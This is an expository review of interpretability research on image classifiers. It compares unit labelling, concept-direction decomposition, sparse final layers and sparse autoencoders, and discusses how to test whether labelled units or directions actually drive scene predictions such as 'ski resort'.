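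For one unit in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, the best label at the start was "pool table", with a score of 0.88. In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. A fixed vocabulary without that word would have produced a misleading label. But "weightlifting" is still incomplete, since the unit also responded clearly to pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the search tends to focus too narrowly on the highest-scoring idea and can miss other things a polysemantic unit responds to.

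How good the labels are again depends on the measure. The CoSy benchmark calculates how often a generated picture of the label activates a unit more strongly than a random photograph does. On the scene-trained ResNet-18, LINE scored 93% and an older method, Describe-and-Dissect, scored 85%. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is among those that fail the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues. They therefore also used a model that matches images with text to estimate how well each validation photograph fits the label, and correlated these estimates with the unit's outputs. Describe-and-Dissect did better on this measure, scoring 0.064 to LINE's 0.051. The order also reversed on the scene-trained ResNet-50.

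Both correlations are very low. Their squares show that the label accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in a unit's output over the whole collection. The image-text model and the rarity of the concepts may each partly explain this. If the airplane unit output 1 above its threshold and 0 below it, its correlation with perfect airplane labels would be only 0.09. A low correlation therefore does not prove that a label is wrong, but it does show that someone who knew only the label could predict little about the unit's response to an ordinary photograph.

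#### Removing the named object

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by intervention. They took Places365 photographs that strongly activated a unit in ResNet-50 and used an image-editing model to remove the object named by the label. The output of the "volcano" unit fell almost to zero when the volcano was removed, as did the output of the "steam train" unit when the train was removed. Removing or altering a barometer reduced the output of the "barometer" unit.

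This is more direct evidence than an overlap score, but the editing is imperfect. In some pictures the editing model left the object in place or changed something else, so a person had to check the results. For one unit, the output rose in one of six edited pictures. Some edited pictures also differed in resolution from the originals, which may have lowered the unit's output by itself.

The choice of photographs also makes a drop in activation more likely, because a picture that activates a unit exceptionally strongly will probably activate it less after almost any change. Removing a different object of similar size from the same picture would show how much of the drop is due to the volcano. Even with that control, the test could not distinguish "volcano" from "mountain" or "smoke", because removing the volcano removes those too. Replacing the volcano with an ordinary mountain would help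 distinguish "volcano" from "mountain".

Mu and Andreas report how an edit changes the network's answer, and Zaigrajew and colleagues report how an edit changes a unit's output. None of these studies tested the snow, mountain, house and tree units of the ski-resort experiment, whose labels are still based on IoU. To test the snow unit, an experimenter could remove the snow from pictures of ski resorts, record both the unit's output and the network's answer, and then run the edited pictures again with the unit's output fixed at its values from the original pictures. If the answer changed back to "ski resort", the snow would have been affecting the decision at least partly through that unit. If it did not, the network might be getting its information about snow from other units as well.

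## Third point of dispute: whether single units are the right parts

If a network spreads its information about snow over several units, a correct label for one of them explains only part of a "ski resort" decision. Some researchers therefore divide a layer into directions, either by fitting them to named concepts or by training a second network to find them in the activations. Others keep single units but retrain the final layer so that each class uses only a few.

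An explanation in any of these parts can add up exactly to the class score, so an exact sum doesn't show which parts are right. Suppose the last layer computes the "ski resort" score from three units with weights 3, 3 and 1, and the units output 2, 1 and 4 for some photograph. Their contributions are 6, 3 and 4, for a score of 13. The same score can also be split between a "snow" direction, which combines 0.8 of unit 1 with 0.6 of unit 2, a "mountain" direction, which is unit 2 alone, and unit 3, which neither direction includes. The class weights equal 3.75 times the snow direction plus 0.75 times the mountain direction plus unit 3, so the contributions are 8.25 from snow, 0.75 from mountain and 4 from unit 3, which also total 13.

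A small number of parts isn't enough either. The class weights (3, 3, 1) are a single direction that accounts for the whole score, but this explains only that the network answered "ski resort" because its evidence for a ski resort was strong. Useful parts have to be simpler than the class, and ideally several classes share them.

### A scene class as a sum of concepts

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, restrict the parts to directions for named objects and object parts. They write the weights *w* of a scene class as

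*w* = *s*₁*q*₁ + *s*₂*q*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*q*ₙ + *r*

where each *q* is the direction of one concept, each *s* is a positive number and *r* is the remainder. If *a* lists the outputs of the last convolutional layer, averaged over all positions, the score of the class splits in the same way:

*w*·*a* + *b* = *s*₁(*q*₁·*a*) + … + *s*ₙ(*q*ₙ·*a*) + *r*·*a* + *b*

The method finds the directions by training a linear classifier for each of 660 concepts on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Each classifier learns to tell whether a position in the layer shows its concept. For each scene class, the method then adds concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the smallest remainder. It allows only positive coefficients, because "sofa" is easier to understand as a reason than "not a sofa".

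The equations require a final layer that takes the averaged outputs directly, as in ResNet. Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 with such a layer and retrained it before decomposing the networks' classes. Their VGG-16 class weights therefore don't describe the network in the ski-resort experiment. For single photographs, the method can use gradients instead of fixed weights, but then each photograph has its own decomposition.

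In one photograph that a network labelled "living room", wall contributed 24.8% of the score, sofa 9.3% and table 6.25%. Other concepts contributed about a fifth, and the remainder was 40.2%. For a "topiary garden", the contributions were hedge (21.0%), palm (7.6%), tail (6.6%), brush (5.7%), sculpture (5.2%), sheep (4.5%) and flower (3.4%), with a remainder of 46.0%. The tail and sheep contributions might reflect hedges clipped into animal shapes, or just a woolly texture.

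The method also reveals odd reasons behind correct answers. VGG-16 correctly labelled one photograph "crosswalk", but the airplane direction was among the main contributors, and a sofa direction contributed to a correct "market" label. Another photograph showed a recreation room with a table covered in playing cards. ResNet-18 labelled it "art school" based on hand, paper and drawing, while VGG-16 labelled it "cafeteria" based on table, chair and map.

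### The size of the remainder

These two remainders are smaller than usual. For scene classification with ResNet-50, Zhou and colleagues report a mean remainder of 65.9%, so the named concepts cover only about a third. They add that even a very long list of concepts might not bring the remainder to zero, because a network can rely on visual features that match no human concept.

Part of the remainder is due to geometry. ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 units, and 660 directions can't span that many dimensions. But in a layer of 512 units, 660 directions could reproduce almost any class weights exactly if the method used enough of them and allowed negative coefficients, even if the concepts had nothing to do with the class. A small remainder is therefore evidence only if the list of concepts is short and its entries make sense.

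A single direction per concept may also be too simple. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) fitted a separate direction to each photograph of a concept instead of one to the whole collection. In DETR, a network that locates objects in images, the directions for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. A network may also represent nearby and distant cars differently, and a direction fitted to all cars would average the two. The same could happen to a snow direction fitted to both distant peaks and the piste in the foreground.

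### What raters made of the explanations

Explaining a decision by single units is a special case of the same equation, in which every *q* is one unit with a label from network dissection, so the two methods can be compared directly. Zhou and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two explanations of the same decision and asked which was more reasonable, on a five-point scale. They collected 200 ratings per pair of methods for each of AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, all trained on Places365. On average, raters preferred concept directions to labelled units in all four networks, and also to heatmaps without names.

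However, an explanation can seem reasonable without being true. One rater preferred the directions for a locker room because they named more things that locker rooms usually contain. By that standard, a rater would prefer a false explanation of "crosswalk" that mentioned stripes and a road to an accurate one that included an airplane direction.

A second test had a more objective answer. Raters compared explanations of the same decision on the same photograph from ResNet-50 and from another network, which was either one of three less accurate networks or a mirrored copy of ResNet-50. With concept directions, they rated ResNet-50 as more reasonable than the less accurate networks and about equal to its mirrored copy. But Grad-CAM, a method that produces one heatmap without concept names, did about as well. The names made explanations more convincing but did little to help raters identify the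 better network.

### Final layers that use few units

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the units of a trained ResNet-50 and replaced only its final layer. A normal final layer gives every class a weight for each of the 2,048 units. The new one minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on its weights *β*:

penalty = *λ* × [(1 − *α*) × ½ Σ*β*² + *α* × Σ|*β*|]

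Penalizing the sum of absolute values sets weak weights to exactly zero, whereas penalizing the sum of squares only shrinks them. Raising *λ* removes more units. The researchers fitted a series of layers and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5% of the best.

On ImageNet, 20 to 30 units per class were enough to keep most of the accuracy. The scene experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on only ten classes of Places365, including "ski slope", "volcano" and "hotel room". Each final layer was also tested with every class keeping only the ten units with its largest weights, and then with every class keeping only the other units.

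| Final layer | All units | Top ten only | All others only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, normal | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Ten scenes, normal | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Ten scenes, sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |

The sparse scene layer is just as accurate when each class keeps only its top ten units, and its accuracy falls to chance when those units are removed. Each scene's score therefore depends on at most about ten of the 2,048 units, and a choice among the ten scenes depends on at most about 100. However, the sparse layer raises the error rate from 16.7% to 22.6%, an increase of about a third.

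In the normal scene layer, each class's top ten units are sufficient but not necessary, because the other units do almost as well without them. This redundancy contrasts sharply with the ski-resort result, where removing 20 units nearly eliminated recognition of the class. Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. Telling a ski slope from a hotel room takes much less information than telling it from 364 other scenes, so a network with 2,048 units can easily carry that information many times over. Wong and colleagues also ranked units by the size of their weights, whereas Bau and colleagues ranked them by how much damage removing them caused.

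Replacing the final layer creates a new classifier, and explaining its decisions does not necessarily explain the original's. The researchers edited ImageNet photographs to add patterns that people had identified in the units, such as a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". These edits consistently changed the sparse-layer network's answer, but only sometimes changed the original network's answer.

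### Predicting the network's choice

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the units to predict what the network would do. They showed Mechanical Turk workers five units that the network used for a class, with each unit's weight and a synthetic picture that strongly activates it. Without being told the class, the workers had to choose which of three photographs the network would give the highest probability of belonging to it.

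Participants chose correctly in 63.0% of tasks for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the normal one, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. For the sparse layer, they were still right in 57.3% of tasks when the correct photograph belonged to a different class, so they weren't just recognising the class from the pictures. This test is stricter than asking people whether an explanation seems reasonable, because an appealing but false explanation would lead them to wrong predictions.

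Part of the gap comes from the number of units. Five units are a fair sample of the 39 that the sparse layer used per class in this test, but they leave out nearly all the units a normal layer adds up. The experiment also used an ImageNet network trained to resist adversarial attacks, whose synthetic pictures are easier to interpret than an ordinary network's, so workers might do worse on a standard scene classifier.

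The sparse layer also helped explain mistakes. In over 30% of its errors on ImageNet, setting one unit to zero corrected the answer. Workers who saw the misclassified photographs reported seeing the pattern of the wrong class's top unit in 70.7% of them, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen unit. For these photographs, an intervention traces the error to one unit, and people can often see what triggered that unit. Single units can thus be workable parts, at least if the layer after them uses only a few.

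### Learning directions without names

Interpretable Basis Decomposition starts with a list of names and leaves much of the score unexplained. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round: it learns directions that account for most of a layer's activity, and someone has to work out afterwards what they mean. It rewrites the activations *x* at one position as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

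where the *d* are learned directions, usually more of them than the layer has units, and the *f* are their strengths, most of which should be zero. With *x̂* for the right-hand side and every direction scaled to length one, training in the standard version minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises using many directions. In the earlier example of a two-unit layer, a white wall activates both units at 0.7. Describing the wall by the two units adds 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 to the second term, while describing it by a separate direction halfway between them adds only 0.99. Training therefore favours giving white walls their own direction.

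The penalty also introduces error. For a single direction of length one with true strength *s*, the best value of *f* minimises (*s* − *f*)² + *λf*, which gives *f* = *s* − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.2, the wall's strength of 0.99 becomes 0.89. The description in this version therefore always leaves out some of the activity, even if the direction is perfect.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many directions as units. Earlier researchers had found units in this network that detect curves at different orientations, with gaps between the orientations. Some of the learned directions matched these units, and others filled several of the gaps. One unit that responded to two very different curves split mainly into three directions, one for each curve and one for both. As Gorton raised the penalty,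 the direction for both curves grew weaker and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the direction for both was a by-product of training.

Many unit labels are weak because they are based only on the images that activate the unit most. Gorton avoided this by checking images from ten levels of activation. But the paper presents selected examples and doesn't measure whether removing a direction changes the network's classification. Curves are also much simpler than scenes such as "ski resort", so we can infer little from the result about a layer like conv5_3.

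InceptionV1 poses a further complication because it splits its layers into parallel branches. Gorton first trained sparse autoencoders on single branches in two layers, then found that many features were spread across branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of features spread across layers. VGG-16 has no branches or connections that skip layers, so all its information about a photograph passes through conv5_3.

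### Unstable directions and missing activity

Units are fixed once the classifier has been trained, but learned directions also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Barez and colleagues list several known failures of this method. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds can learn different directions. Some directions are dead, meaning they are never active, and some duplicate others. A broad concept may also split into several narrow ones, or a narrow direction may take over some of the cases that belong to a broader one. Someone who traces a decision to a "groomed snow" direction therefore needs to check that a second autoencoder finds it too.

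Reconstruction error matters if the missing activity affects the classifier's answer. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured how much variance could be removed from the activations of DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels, before performance dropped on different tasks. They made the activations coarser in steps and gave them to simple classifiers trained on the original activations. Performance on classification and on marking objects hardly changed until about 20% of the variance was gone, while for depth estimation the limit was only about 10%.

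A sparse autoencoder that keeps 80% of the variance might therefore be good enough for naming scenes. However, making values coarser spreads the error fairly evenly, while an autoencoder may consistently leave out particular features, such as rare ones. If these included the features of one scene, accuracy on that scene could fall sharply with little change in average accuracy, as can happen when someone removes a unit.

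### Concepts that need several directions

Fel and colleagues argue that single directions are the wrong parts too. They returned to the curves in InceptionV1 and concluded that both units and autoencoder directions give a "fractured view" of one continuous structure. A curve's orientation can be anywhere from 0 to 360 degrees, but each unit or direction responds to only part of that range. Their alternative learns blocks of directions that switch on and off together. A single block stayed active for all orientations, and the activation's position within the block showed which way the curve pointed.

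Stating which 30 of 3,000 directions are active takes about 239 bits. If the directions are grouped into blocks of three, stating which 10 of the 1,000 blocks are active takes only about 78. The block method must also record the values inside each block and the reconstruction error, but even with these included, blocks of two to four directions described DINOv3's activations in fewer bits than single directions did. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

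Fel and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial data with known components. Blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each component, and single directions about 53%. But they had built the data as sums of the curved, low-dimensional shapes that blocks are designed to find. The test therefore shows that the method works if its assumption holds, but not whether it holds for "snow" in a scene classifier. A compact description also doesn't show that the later layers use whole blocks, since they might use only one direction from each.

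### From clear features to effects on the answer

Like a single unit, a direction can have an obvious meaning but little influence. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, to recognise types of aircraft, then trained an autoencoder on its last stage. Sharma warns that consistent top images don't establish that a direction influences the classification. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, also argue for testing such features by intervention.

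The place where a direction is active can also be misleading. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied vision transformers, which mix information from the whole image. They found that the patches that caused a direction to respond were often not the ones where it was active. One direction seemed to respond to open mouths but also required eyes and a nose. Inserting the patches that their method identified changed the response more effectively than inserting the most active ones. Since a position in conv5_3 depends on most of the photograph, a snow direction there could have the same problem.

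In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) tested whether a learned direction has the same effect each time by removing one active direction in many contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the model's output scores. Few directions changed the scores in one consistent way. Directions tied to fixed information, such as facts, had more orderly effects than those involved in operations that depend on context, but even the orderly effects usually varied in several dimensions. They studied models that respond to prompts, so the proportions may differ in a scene classifier.

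The effect of removing a unit or direction also depends on the layer. If only a linear layer follows, as in ResNet, removing a direction shifts the 365 scores in the same proportions for every photograph, and only the size of the shift varies. After conv5_3, two fully connected layers set negative values to zero, so removing a snow direction could lower "ski resort" in one photograph and raise "igloo" in another. Averaging the damage over a class would hide this variation between photographs, whether the part removed was a unit or a direction.

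### Testing whether people understand a part

Researchers often judge by eye whether a unit or direction is interpretable. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a more objective test, which Zimmermann and colleagues used in the same year. Participants see nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it very weakly, then try to pick the image that fits the strong group. The unit's score is the percentage of participants who choose correctly. The test needs no list of concepts, so a unit for vertical rails can score well even though network dissection has no label for it.

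But like many unit labels, the score reflects only the extremes of the unit's range. Using images from the middle of that range would make the test more relevant to the classifier's decisions.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses two harder tasks. Participants see a synthetic picture that strongly activates a feature, along with real images and heatmaps of where the feature is active. In one task, they click where they expect to find the feature in a new image. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. Clicking on the right place is harder than choosing between whole images, because a person who has noticed only that all the examples are mountain scenes won't know whether to click on the snow, the sky or the trees.

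### The ski-resort test with directions

The procedure that Bau and colleagues used to test units could also test learned directions. An experimenter would train a sparse autoencoder on conv5_3 and remove one direction at a time by subtracting its contribution, *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, from the original activations. Using the original activations keeps the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so reconstruction error doesn't count as damage. The experimenter would then rank the directions by the resulting drop in accuracy, remove the top 20 together as in the original test, and compare the total drop with the 27.9 points lost by removing 20 units.

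Subtraction can produce negative values, which conv5_3 never outputs. Setting those values to zero would fix this but also change other directions slightly. Selecting 20 directions would also not be comparable to selecting 20 units, since 20 of 4,096 directions are a much smaller share of the layer than 20 of 512 units.

More importantly, an autoencoder trained so close to the output may learn a direction for "ski resort" itself. Removing that direction could do more damage than removing 20 units without revealing any simpler parts. A fair comparison would count only directions that are also active in other scenes, such as forests, mountain villages and snowy streets, and would also report how much each removal affects the classification of those scenes.
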